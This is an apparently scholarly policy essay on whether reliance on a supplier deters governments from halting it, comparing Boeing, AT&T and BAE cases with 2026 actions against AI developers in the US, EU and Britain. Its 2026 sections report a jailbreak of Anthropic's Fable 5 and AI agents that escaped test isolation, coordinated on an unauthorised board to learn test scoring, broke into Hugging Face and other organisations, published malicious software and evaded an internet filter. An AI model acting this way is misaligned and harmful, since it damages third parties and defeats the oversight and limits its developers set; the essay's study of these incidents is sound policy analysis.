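When a US contractor commits fraud or another serious offence, an agency can debar it, usually for up to three years. A debarred company cannot receive new federal contracts, but its existing ones normally continue. A suspension has the same effect while an investigation is under way. The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for government purchasing, allows an exception if the head of an agency finds a "compelling reason" to buy from the company anyway.

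The Defense Department's supplement to these rules gives examples of compelling reasons, including that only the banned contractor can provide the product, that the need is urgent, or that national defence requires it. Reliance on a contractor is therefore a legal ground for not enforcing the ban, and greater reliance makes the exception easier to justify. The official who relies on the contractor also makes the finding, as the War and Navy secretaries did in 1942. The department must at least put its decision on a public file.

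The exception limits the damage a ban does to the government, which can make officials more willing to impose one. In July 2003 the Air Force suspended three Boeing units that launched satellites, after finding that Boeing had obtained thousands of pages of documents from its competitor Lockheed Martin. The suspension lasted 20 months, though the Air Force used waivers to buy some launches from Boeing during that time. It could also move several launches to Lockheed, which had a comparable rocket. In 2006 the two companies combined their launch businesses with the Pentagon's support, so the Air Force could no longer punish one by giving its launches to the other.

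A debarment, like the supply-chain-risk designation of Anthropic, is not a halt. An equivalent exception in a halt order would let the armed forces keep using a model that the public could not. This would remove most of S from the government's calculation but do nothing about a danger from the military's own copies.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Boeing makes fighters, tankers, military helicopters and satellites, and few companies would be harder for the Pentagon to replace. American regulators still acted against its best-selling airliner, so reliance does not always protect a supplier.

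Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. China's regulator grounded the MAX the day after the second crash, and European regulators followed. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) said on March 12 that it had no basis for grounding the aircraft, but did so the next day after seeing new evidence that the two crashes were similar. It lifted the grounding in November 2020. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new MAX in flight. The FAA temporarily grounded 171 aircraft of that type, then capped MAX production at 38 a month until October 2025.

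The armed forces did not need the MAX. The navy's P-8 patrol aircraft and other military versions of the 737 are based on an older generation of the aircraft, and neither order affected them. No defence official had to explain how a mission would go ahead without the MAX, so S was close to zero for the military. This supports the view that the FAA could act because the MAX was separate from Boeing's defence work.

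But the military did have something to lose, because the grounding cost Boeing billions of dollars and weakened a company on which the Pentagon would depend for decades. The economic cost (E) was also high, since Boeing was one of the country's largest exporters. The FAA still kept the aircraft on the ground for 20 months. Officials will also stop using military products. After an Osprey crashed off Japan in November 2023 and killed eight airmen, the US armed forces grounded their entire Osprey fleet for three months, even though they were using the aircraft, because the danger fell on their own people.

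In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the FAA by misleading its staff about the flight-control software involved in the crashes. Under a deferred prosecution agreement, the department would drop the charge if Boeing paid about $2.5 billion and met certain conditions for three years. In May 2024 prosecutors said Boeing had broken the agreement, and in July it agreed to plead guilty. A conviction would have put its government contracts in question, and the Pentagon said it would study the plea agreement before deciding what to do.

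The question never had to be answered, because the case ended without a conviction. A judge rejected the plea agreement in December 2024, partly over how the parties would choose an independent monitor. In May 2025 the Justice Department, under a new administration, agreed not to prosecute Boeing in return for more than $1.1 billion in penalties, compensation and spending on safety. The judge dismissed the case that November.

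The regulator grounded the aircraft, but prosecutors did not obtain a conviction against Boeing. The criminal case is compatible with the claim that reliance protects suppliers, because a conviction would have affected all of the company's contracts, including those for defence, while the grounding applied to only one product. However, it is weak evidence for that claim. There is no public evidence that the Pentagon asked the Justice Department for leniency, and the department makes similar agreements with many companies that sell nothing to the military. Boeing had also been willing to plead guilty, presumably because it expected the Pentagon to keep buying.

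### Four conditions

Enforcement seems to have been easier when officials could separate the product from defence work, when the person deciding did not answer to the customer, when the public had already seen a disaster, and when the military had a substitute.

| Case | Separable from defence work | Who decided | Visible disaster | Substitute for the military | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
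| Antitrust suits, from 1942 | Rarely | War and Navy secretaries, subject to the president | No | Rarely | Mostly delay |
| AT&T, 1956 | No | Justice Department | No | No | No break-up |
| AT&T, 1982 | Mostly | Head of the Antitrust Division | No | Not for the network | Break-up |
| BAE, 2006 | No | SFO director, on others' security advice | No | No, for Saudi intelligence | Inquiry dropped |
| Boeing rockets, 2003 | Partly | Air Force | No | Yes | Suspension with exceptions |
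| Boeing 737 MAX, 2019 | Yes | FAA | Yes | Not needed | 20-month grounding |

Separability fits the outcomes best, although anyone rating the cases on it already knows how each one ended. Enforcement does not require a disaster, since the government broke up AT&T without one. In the BAE case, a formally independent decision-maker was not enough to ensure enforcement. In 2003 the customer itself made the decision and still enforced the rules, because it had another rocket. Six cases are too few to show how much each condition contributes, especially since several tend to occur together.

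### Where the comparison with AI fails

A company that builds both airliners and fighters builds them as different machines, but a frontier developer's military and public products may be versions of one model, as Claude Gov and the commercial Claude are. A deployment halt could still exempt the government's copies. A training halt would be harder to limit to public products, because the next public and military models would probably come from the same training run.

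Aviation also has a different default from AI. An airliner needs the regulator's approval to fly, so once the FAA had grounded the MAX, it stayed on the ground until Boeing could prove it was safe. An American AI developer generally needs no such approval, so its model stays in use while officials delay or fail to decide, unless a law sets a different default in advance, as automatic termination rules do for some weapons programmes.

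A grounding also works because nobody can copy an aircraft and fly it elsewhere, whereas a thief could copy a model's weights and run them elsewhere. The MAX was still competitive after 20 months on the ground, but a training halt that long would probably use up the American lead over China. None of the peacetime cases put officials under that kind of pressure, though the BAE inquiry came close. Shortly before Wardle ended it, Prince Bandar had spent a week in Paris negotiating to buy fighters from France instead.

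The 1942 agreement is the most attractive precedent for an official who wants both defence and enforcement, since it was meant to delay antitrust cases without dropping them. The delay was tolerable because much of the harm was financial, and a court could still break up a cartel in 1947. If an AI model helped someone attack a hospital network or build a biological weapon during such a delay, prosecuting the developer later would not undo the harm.

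## A halt ordered in June 2026 and none ordered after the summer's break-ins

The older cases come from different industries and decades, so many things besides reliance could explain why officials acted in some and not others. Two episodes from 2026 are easier to compare because the same administration handled both within a few months and both involved Anthropic. In June, the Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models over a weakness that, according to the company, had caused no harm. During the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic reported that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computer systems, and the government is not known to have ordered either company to stop anything.

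### The order of June 12

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic sold Fable 5 to the general public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous cybersecurity requests. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations that use it to defend computer networks.

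Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, Anthropic received an "is-informed" letter from the Commerce Department, effective immediately. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes this kind of letter as a confidential notice telling one company that it now needs a licence to export something. Anthropic would need a licence to export either model or to give any foreign person, including its own employees, access to it. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the extension of export controls to AI models and access to them unprecedented.

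CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the letter did not order a general shutdown. American citizens and lawful residents could legally have kept using both models, but Anthropic had no quick way to tell them from foreign users, so it cut off everyone.

The result was a deployment halt for two models. Anthropic's other models stayed on sale, and the order did not stop the company from training new ones. The order may have slowed Anthropic's research a little, because some of the engineers who had developed the restricted models were foreign citizens and lost access to them.

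### The reported jailbreak and Amazon's part in it

The letter did not explain what the government was worried about. Anthropic understood the problem to be a jailbreak, a prompting method that gets around a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had found prompts that made Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how an attacker could exploit one.

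CNN reported that the government learned of the jailbreak from a "trusted partner", which it identified as Amazon (Gold, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). Other companies also warned the Commerce Department, according to reports cited in Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House before the letter went out. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), declined to confirm this at a House hearing in July. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the department's evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026).

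The severity of the jailbreak is disputed. The government says it gave Fable 5's users the capabilities of Mythos. Anthropic tested eight other models on the one vulnerability that Fable 5 had shown how to exploit, and says that all of them, including its own small Haiku 4.5, produced the same demonstration. If so, taking Fable 5 off the market denied attackers almost nothing. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, and it is also the source for the claim that evaluators at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

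On the day of the order, Anthropic objected that the government was applying a standard no developer could meet. Nobody yet knows how to make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so recalling every model with a narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments", according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company still said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law.

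The Commerce Department made this decision largely by itself. When a company applies for an export licence, the departments of State, Defense and Energy review the application. Kessler told the House committee that an is-informed letter does not require their formal sign-off, and that this one had not gone through interagency review. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies therefore had no formal chance to object to an order that would cut off a model some of them wanted.

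### How the models came back

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick eased the restrictions in two steps. On June 26 he allowed "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the partners included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Anthropic described the group's members as organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure.

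On June 30 Lutnick lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned to the public the next day. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that it had been unavailable for 18 days. Mythos 5 stayed limited to approved American organisations while Anthropic and the government discussed who else should have it, so officials kept some say over access to it after lifting the legal restriction.

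In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity to the government, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic also trained a new classifier that, by the company's own figures, blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but also refuses harmless programming requests more often.

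Anthropic's public commitments went further than that. It promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, assign staff to work beside government testers, and set aside computing power for government research. Some of this continued work it was already doing. But Executive Order 14409, signed ten days before the letter, had only invited developers to share models before release. Within a month, the government had these public promises from a company it had just ordered to halt.

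### A request to OpenAI, and one that Anthropic refused

In the same weeks, the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. OpenAI agreed, but said it did not "believe this kind of government access process should become the long-term default". OpenAI had not yet launched the model, so the request only delayed public access, by less than two weeks, and it did not restrict training.

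The government gave Anthropic an order and OpenAI a request, but Anthropic seems to have received a request too. Bove cites a Politico report that the administration asked the company to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted. That request would only have made sense between June 9 and June 12, while the model was on sale. If the report is right, officials asked both companies first and used the law against the one that refused.

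### The summer's break-ins

Between July 11 and 13, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The agents were undergoing a test of their cyber abilities and were supposed to be isolated. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reconstructed the episode in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored.

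On July 30 Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, with some of the break-ins as early as April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that one of the models, Mythos 5, published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September.

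The Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI's agents had also probed US government websites over the summer. On September 20, an OpenAI agent in a training run got past a filter meant to keep it off the internet and asked an outside chatbot questions, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

| 2026 | Event | Government's response | Company's response |
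|---|---|---|---|
| June 12 | Reported jailbreak of Fable 5 | Order restricting foreign access | Switched off two models for everyone |
| June 26 | OpenAI ready to launch GPT-5.6 | Request for a limited launch | Agreed |
| July 11–13 | OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | Senate inquiry, no known order | Paused some training |
| July 30 | Anthropic discloses three break-ins | No known order | Paused some tests and training |
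| September 20 | OpenAI agent evades an internet filter | No known order | Paused more training |

The June order was a response to a demonstration that had injured nobody. No halt was ordered after the July attacks, although they had real victims and so, judged by the harm done, gave stronger grounds for one.

### What the government did instead

On August 4 the White House met with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies to discuss how the government would review new models. Executive Order 14409 had called for a review framework in early June, before any of the recent incidents in which models apparently went rogue became public, so the meeting would probably have happened without them. SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) describes the meeting in the context of those incidents.

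The reviews are voluntary for companies, and the White House showed the details only to a select group of them, according to Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. According to New York Times reporting in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it*, officials told the companies that they would check whether new models could help make biological weapons, or break into classified systems and the networks that control nuclear weapons. The same article reports that models whose code users can customise are exempt.

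Such a review would probably not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during one of OpenAI's own tests. A developer may already have spent months running a model as an agent before a government tester receives the finished version. *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry 'unpredictable' governance* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Senate Democrats called the administration's approach to AI "unpredictable" on the day of the meeting.

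Two investigations were also under way by September. Republican Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection and competition law, confirmed that it was examining Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. An FTC investigation can end in a binding order, so this was the closest the government came to compulsion. However, Axios reported that the FTC investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, so it cannot have been a response to that disclosure.

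The accord that six companies signed at the White House on September 29 came closer to addressing the summer's break-ins. The companies promised to work to ensure that their tools do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. HotHardware's *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence* reported that outside auditors will check each company's systems and send their findings to a committee of that company's own board. The accord does not give those findings to any official who could order a halt. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that Washington was considering giving the accord legal force, while El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* said that Trump had ruled out federal regulation.

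On October 4 Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. Its stated purpose is to coordinate the government's efforts so that America "continues to lead the World" in AI, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The group has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government's role should be. At its first meeting it asked the president's science advisers to study the risks in three areas, including "model control and accountability", according to the conservative outlet RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that it also told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility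 will not be tolerated". Nothing published at the time of Trump's announcement gave the Force a role in enforcing the accord.

The Force met the six companies on December 3 and set dates for their auditors and board committees. The companies committed to minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027, but promised only that they "will aim to" have a board committee review their compliance by then, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). In June, Anthropic had to obey the halt order within hours, three days after releasing the models. The accord's first deadline, December 31, falls more than five months after the attack on Hugging Face.

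By early December, no other binding government order against an American developer's models had become public. Is-informed letters are confidential, so an undisclosed one could exist. The June letter became known because Anthropic announced it and Bloomberg published the text. A second order that withdrew a popular model from public use would be almost impossible to hide, but a company could more easily keep quiet about one that covered an unreleased model.

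### The companies' own pauses

After the July attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it was preparing to release. In reinforcement learning, a model improves by trying tasks and receiving scores. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic stopped its outside cyber tests and suspended its riskier training exercises for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

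The September pause went further. OpenAI said it would stop other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them that involved outside tools. It would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. Days later, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October, because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said his company had also delayed a model over safety and security concerns.

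All of these were pauses rather than halts, because each company chose what to stop and when to restart. In the part of OpenAI's work that they covered, the pauses went further than the June order had at Anthropic, because that order did not restrict training.

### Whether the law explains the difference

Export controls govern who may receive a technology, so they suited a worry about foreigners misusing a product already on sale but are much less suited to an accident inside a developer's own test. Requiring OpenAI to get a licence for foreign users would not have stopped its American engineers from running the same agents again. No federal official has express power to stop a domestic training run, so an official who wanted to make OpenAI stop training in July would have had to find some other authority or ask Congress for a new one.

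But the tool did not fit well in June either. *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users in a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but applied it to foreigners from every country. It is also doubtful that answering a user's question "exports" a model. BIS wrote in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it, and someone who types a prompt into Fable 5 never sees its weights or code. A lawsuit filed on June 23 challenges the order partly on this ground.

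Officials who were willing to stretch the law that far in June could have done so again. For example, Commerce could have required a licence for OpenAI's next release until the company explained what had gone wrong. Kessler still considered the power usable in mid-July, around the time Hugging Face disclosed the attack. When Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward, Kessler answered that companies know BIS has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". Legal limits therefore largely explain why nobody ordered a training halt over the summer, but they explain much less about why nobody restricted a release.

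### Ill will towards Anthropic

The administration had been fighting Anthropic since February, when the company refused to drop its limits on military use. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, found it incoherent to loosen export controls on China and then use the first controls on AI models "to blast an American company". OpenAI, which was on better terms with the government, received only a request.

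The events of July count against this explanation. Anthropic admitted that month that its models had broken into three organisations, which gave a hostile administration a far better reason for an order than the jailbreak had. One of those models was Mythos 5, which Commerce had restricted in June. Officials who mainly wanted to hurt Anthropic would very likely have restricted it again, but the government is not known to have done so.

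Ill will may still have influenced the June order. By the end of July Anthropic had made its commitments, and Bove describes an uneasy truce between the company and the government, so relations may simply have improved. The Pentagon was an exception. Its technology chief, Emil Michael, had said in May that Anthropic could do nothing to regain the department's favor, but the department did not issue the June order.

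### Industry influence

Companies influenced policy in 2026, but not always towards leniency. In May Trump scrapped a draft executive order that would have made developers submit their models for a safety review of up to 90 days. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and others had persuaded him that it was too strict and would help Chinese competitors. The same month, people at the leading developers told Axios that they were cooperating with the White House to avoid "more draconian steps" (*New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*, 2026). But the warning that apparently led to the June order also came from a company.

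By September the leading developers were asking for more regulation than the government would give them. OpenAI called for mandatory national rules and Amodei wanted the whole industry to slow down, but Trump offered them a non-binding accord. The companies may have been asking for rules that suited them, and none is known to have asked for an order against itself. Still, because the frontier developers were asking for regulation, their lobbying does not explain why Trump declined to impose it.

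### Pauses and cooperation

The government has less reason to order a developer to stop if the developer has already paused. While the pause lasts, it lowers p, the chance in the earlier formula that carrying on causes the harm, so an additional order would avert very little harm.

The timing only partly fits this explanation. OpenAI announced its first pause on August 18, two weeks after the White House meeting and almost a month after it had traced the attack to its own agents, though officials may have known about the pause earlier. OpenAI resumed its largest run on August 28, and another agent evaded its restrictions 23 days later. If the government had been relying on OpenAI's judgment, the new evasion would have given it good reason to set conditions for the next restart, but OpenAI set them itself.

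A broader version of this explanation fits the record better than the others so far. Officials seem to use binding power only when a company refuses to cooperate. The June order came after Amodei reportedly refused to withdraw Fable 5, and Lutnick lifted it once Anthropic accepted the government's terms. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 when asked and received no order. After the break-ins, both companies disclosed what had happened, attended the August talks and paused some of their work. Kessler's warning about "tools" was aimed at companies that ignore the voluntary route, and in October Michael threatened uncooperative developers with export controls.

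This explanation rests on very few cases, and the first depends on a single report of what Amodei was asked to do. It is also partly circular, since officials can call a company cooperative when they never wanted to act against it. But if cooperation does protect a developer from an order, the government can halt an uncooperative company's safe model sooner than a cooperative company's dangerous one.

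### China and the kind of danger officials feared

Fear of helping Chinese competitors changed at least one decision in 2026, when it helped kill the 90-day review in May. The New York Times reported that when more than 1,300 AI workers called for slower development, some people inside the administration responded "What about China?" and feared losing a lead they put at roughly six months.

Worry about the race can also explain the June order. Keeping an American model away from foreigners protects the American lead, whereas stopping OpenAI's training would have reduced it. The order also cut off Americans, which a government worried about the race should have disliked, but the administration restored access to American organisations first. When Lutnick lifted the controls, he said the work with Anthropic would "strengthen America's leadership in AI".

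Officials also seem to have worried more about hostile people using a model than about a model acting by itself. In June they feared that attackers would get past Fable 5's safeguards, and in August the dangers they listed for the companies were weapons and attacks on secret networks. The New York Times reported that month that Trump had shown no concern in recent weeks about agents breaking out of their confines or into outside companies. For a president without that concern, p is close to zero for accidents like the one at Hugging Face, however much harm a loss of control might do. The accord's promise about unintended hacking suggests that the administration had begun to take the problem more seriously by late September, though not seriously enough to compel anyone to act.

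Together, race framing and this narrower view of the danger explain more of why the government ordered a halt in June but none after the summer's break-ins than ill will or lobbying does. They also help explain why cooperation was enough for the government, since it never wanted to slow the companies down.

### Where reliance shows

The National Security Agency's reliance on Mythos did not prevent the Commerce Department from issuing the June order. One possible reason is that Commerce could send an is-informed letter without the Defense Department's agreement. Another possible reason is that nobody at Commerce expected a rule about foreigners to cut off Americans' access to the models as well.

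The government's reliance on the models shows more clearly in how the order ended. Mythos 5, the more dangerous of the two models, came back about five days before Fable 5, and federal agencies were among the first to get it. A government concerned only with the models' capabilities would have restored Fable 5 first. Officials instead lifted the restriction for the users they most needed to protect and kept it for the public, much as the Air Force used waivers to keep buying launches from Boeing in 2003. Most of these users were companies, however, so this is evidence of a wider dependence on the model for cyber defence, not only of military need.

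The Air Force similarly wavered over the Pentagon's ban. In mid-July it told contractors to remove Anthropic's products from weapons and control software by September 1, but a month later it told them to stand by. The New York Times saw the change as a sign of Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's dilemma over how to punish Anthropic without weakening the armed forces. Legal caution may explain it just as well, since the Pentagon called the change temporary and the Air Force said its guidance could change again depending on the litigation.

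There is almost no direct evidence of why the government ordered no halt after the summer's break-ins. OpenAI's models had by then taken over much of Claude's work for the military, so halting the models already in use would have disrupted that work. But no official is publicly known to have given this as a reason for not ordering a halt, and an order to stop training would not have interrupted the military's use of existing models.

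The Pentagon does not appear to have objected publicly to OpenAI's pauses, as one would expect if a short training pause does it little harm. It also had alternatives. In August an official told the New York Times that the department had put a version of Google's Gemini into use within four days of its commercial release. However, the department may have complained to OpenAI privately. Most of the pauses with known lengths lasted only weeks, which is too short to show what it would do if its suppliers stopped improving their models for a year.

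The military and the intelligence agencies have had a bigger part in these decisions since October. Clayton, who oversees the intelligence agencies, leads the Super Intelligence Force, and Michael helps him run it. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) also lists Hegseth and Sacks as members. If Commerce proposed another order like the one in June, officials whose staff use the models could now object before it went out. They could also demand such an order themselves, as Michael's threat shows.

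## Britain, the European Union and China

Almost all the evidence about AI so far comes from the United States, where one government both buys from the leading developers and could halt them. The European Union splits these roles, since the Commission can halt a model but the armed forces belong to the member states. Britain has neither a frontier developer of its own nor a law for halting one. China has several leading developers and a ruling party that has punished its biggest technology companies. If reliance protects developers, governments that rely on them less should be more willing to halt them.

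| | Own leading developer | Military use of it | Halt power | Use of the power by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Mistral, behind the American leaders | Yes, in France | Deployment halt within the EU market | Requests for information |
| Britain | None; Google DeepMind is in London but has an American owner | Does not arise; the military buys from American suppliers | None written for AI models | None |
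| China | Several, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba | Yes, to an unknown extent | Clearance before public release, and wide informal power over companies | No known halt of a leading model over safety |

### France's defence of Mistral

Former researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta founded Mistral AI in Paris in April 2023. That November, as negotiators were settling the last parts of the EU's AI Act, France, Germany and Italy objected to binding rules for general-purpose models. They proposed that developers follow codes of conduct instead, at first without penalties. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who had become a shareholder in Mistral, also campaigned against the rules.

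The negotiators adopted binding rules in December anyway, but they reserved the heaviest duties for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, which Mistral's models at the time probably did not reach. Within days, President Emmanuel Macron complained that Europe would be regulating things it no longer produced.

France wanted a European competitor to the American companies and feared that rules would stifle it. Mistral was then less than a year old and had no known important military role, so France was not protecting a supplier its army needed. In the formula's terms, France was worried about its position against rivals (R) and the economic cost (E) before it had any military services to lose (S).

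The military work came later, in January 2026, when the French armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement giving all its services access to Mistral's models on infrastructure that France controls. Part of Mistral's appeal is that it is French, so an American model would be a poor substitute even if it worked better. Mistral may therefore be harder for France to replace than its technical ranking suggests.

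### The AI Act's national-security exclusion

The AI Act exempts AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether by a public body or a private company (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 2*). Negotiators settled this wording in the final stages of the talks (Verfassungsblog, *The AI Act National Security Exception*). The official reasons are that the EU treaties leave national security to the member states and that international law already governs military matters (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Recital 24*).

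Because the exclusion covers only AI systems used "exclusively" for defence, a developer that sells one model to both the public and an army must still follow the Act for what it sells to the public. If the Commission withdrew a Mistral model from the market, French companies would lose it, but the French armed forces could probably keep running a copy used only for defence. This is not certain, because the exclusion applies to AI systems while the withdrawal power applies to general-purpose models, which the Act treats separately.

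Like the "compelling reason" exception in American procurement law, the exclusion should make it easier to order a halt to deployment, but it does not reduce any danger from the military's own copies.

According to Verfassungsblog, other laws and the difficulty of separating national security from public security will probably limit the exclusion. For example, an interior ministry might use one model against both terrorists and burglars, and it is unclear which rules would apply. A government that wanted to keep a model in use would have a reason to classify as much of the model's work as possible as national security. But in cases about stored phone and internet records, the EU's Court of Justice has held that a member state cannot escape EU law merely by invoking national security.

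### What the Commission has done since August

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on August 2, 2026, about three weeks after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, puts the maximum fine at 3% of a provider's global turnover or €15 million. The European Commission's *Article 93* allows officials to open a "structured dialogue" with a provider before they ask it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

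The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal questions in late August. It asked developers how they secure their models, monitor them after release and use outside experts to test them. It sent a separate set of questions to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The recipients included Chinese companies, Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office's tone has changed; he had found it very cooperative until then.

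On November 6 the office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions about how many incidents there had been, which had affected Europe, which models were involved and what the companies had changed. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the companies had filed reports but the Commission still lacked a full picture and had learned of some incidents from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She thought the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. She said enforcement always begins with requests for information, but the Commission could also open investigations.

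It isn't clear whether the Act covers the summer's break-ins. Some lawyers say it applies only to models already on the market, whereas the agents escaped from tests. A Commission official answered that the rules don't apply during testing but do if a model gets out and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, this broad reading is likely to lead to the first court battles over the Act.

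In an open letter, The Future Society and other groups asked EU leaders to follow up the Commission's questions with its full range of powers, up to fines and removal from the market, and to provide the means to check what developers report about themselves, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. No withdrawal had become public by early December.

The Commission has no army, so military reliance cannot have influenced it as it might have influenced Washington. If such reliance were the main reason governments hold back, the Commission should have moved faster than the Americans. Its caution has simpler explanations. Its powers are new, their reach is disputed, and the unit that evaluates models has only 36 staff, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). Trump has also threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules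 hurt American companies. European businesses depend on American models, and that dependence could deter the Commission in much the same way as military reliance.

A case against Mistral would be a better test, because a member state's armed forces use its models and the Commission alone could withdraw them. The Commission is not known to have opened one, and Mistral has signed the voluntary code of practice that developers can use to show they comply.

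### British agreements with American developers

Google DeepMind does much of its research in London. But *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) counts Britain as a country without a frontier developer, because Alphabet owns DeepMind and its most capable models are American products. Parliament could still pass a law binding DeepMind's British offices and staff, though Google might respond by moving the work elsewhere.

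So far ministers have preferred agreements. Britain signed non-binding memorandums of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025, OpenAI that July and Google DeepMind that December. All three cover the use of AI in public services and cooperation with the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models. OpenAI's also covers investment in British data centres. The government wants these companies as suppliers and investors while its institute tests their models.

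The institute has no statutory right to see a model before release. Leading developers agreed at the Bletchley summit in November 2023 to let governments test their models beforehand, but Politico reported five months later that most had not given Britain this access. Access improved later in 2024, when the institute tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their launch.

In July 2026 the institute and its American counterpart compared the cyber skills of Moonshot's Kimi K3 with those of leading American models. They ran the American models with safeguards switched off, which would have been hard to do without the developers' help. A developer that disliked the institute's findings could withdraw this help, although none is publicly known to have threatened to. But anyone with enough chips can test an open-weight model like Kimi K3 without permission once its weights are public.

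The Labour Party won the 2024 election after promising binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. By the autumn of 2026 its government had not introduced a bill. British newspapers reported in early 2025 that ministers were delaying it to stay in line with the Trump administration, and a long dispute over AI and copyright also held up legislation. If the reports are right, Britain's reliance on American goodwill has protected the developers from binding rules, before the government has even had to consider halting them.

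Britain has no halt power designed for AI, so its case doesn't show whether a government would use one. But the absence of a bill, like France's position in 2023, suggests that a government's interest in AI companies can also affect whether such a power is created. The military's part in Britain's delay is hard to judge, because little is public about how far the Ministry of Defence's operations depend on a frontier model. The ministry does buy AI and cloud services from American companies including Palantir and Google.

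### What a country without a developer can stop

A government without a leading developer can still stop people in its country from using a model. On March 31, 2023, Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. It restored the service four weeks later, after giving users more information and control over their data and adding an age check. In January 2025 the same authority acted against DeepSeek's chatbot.

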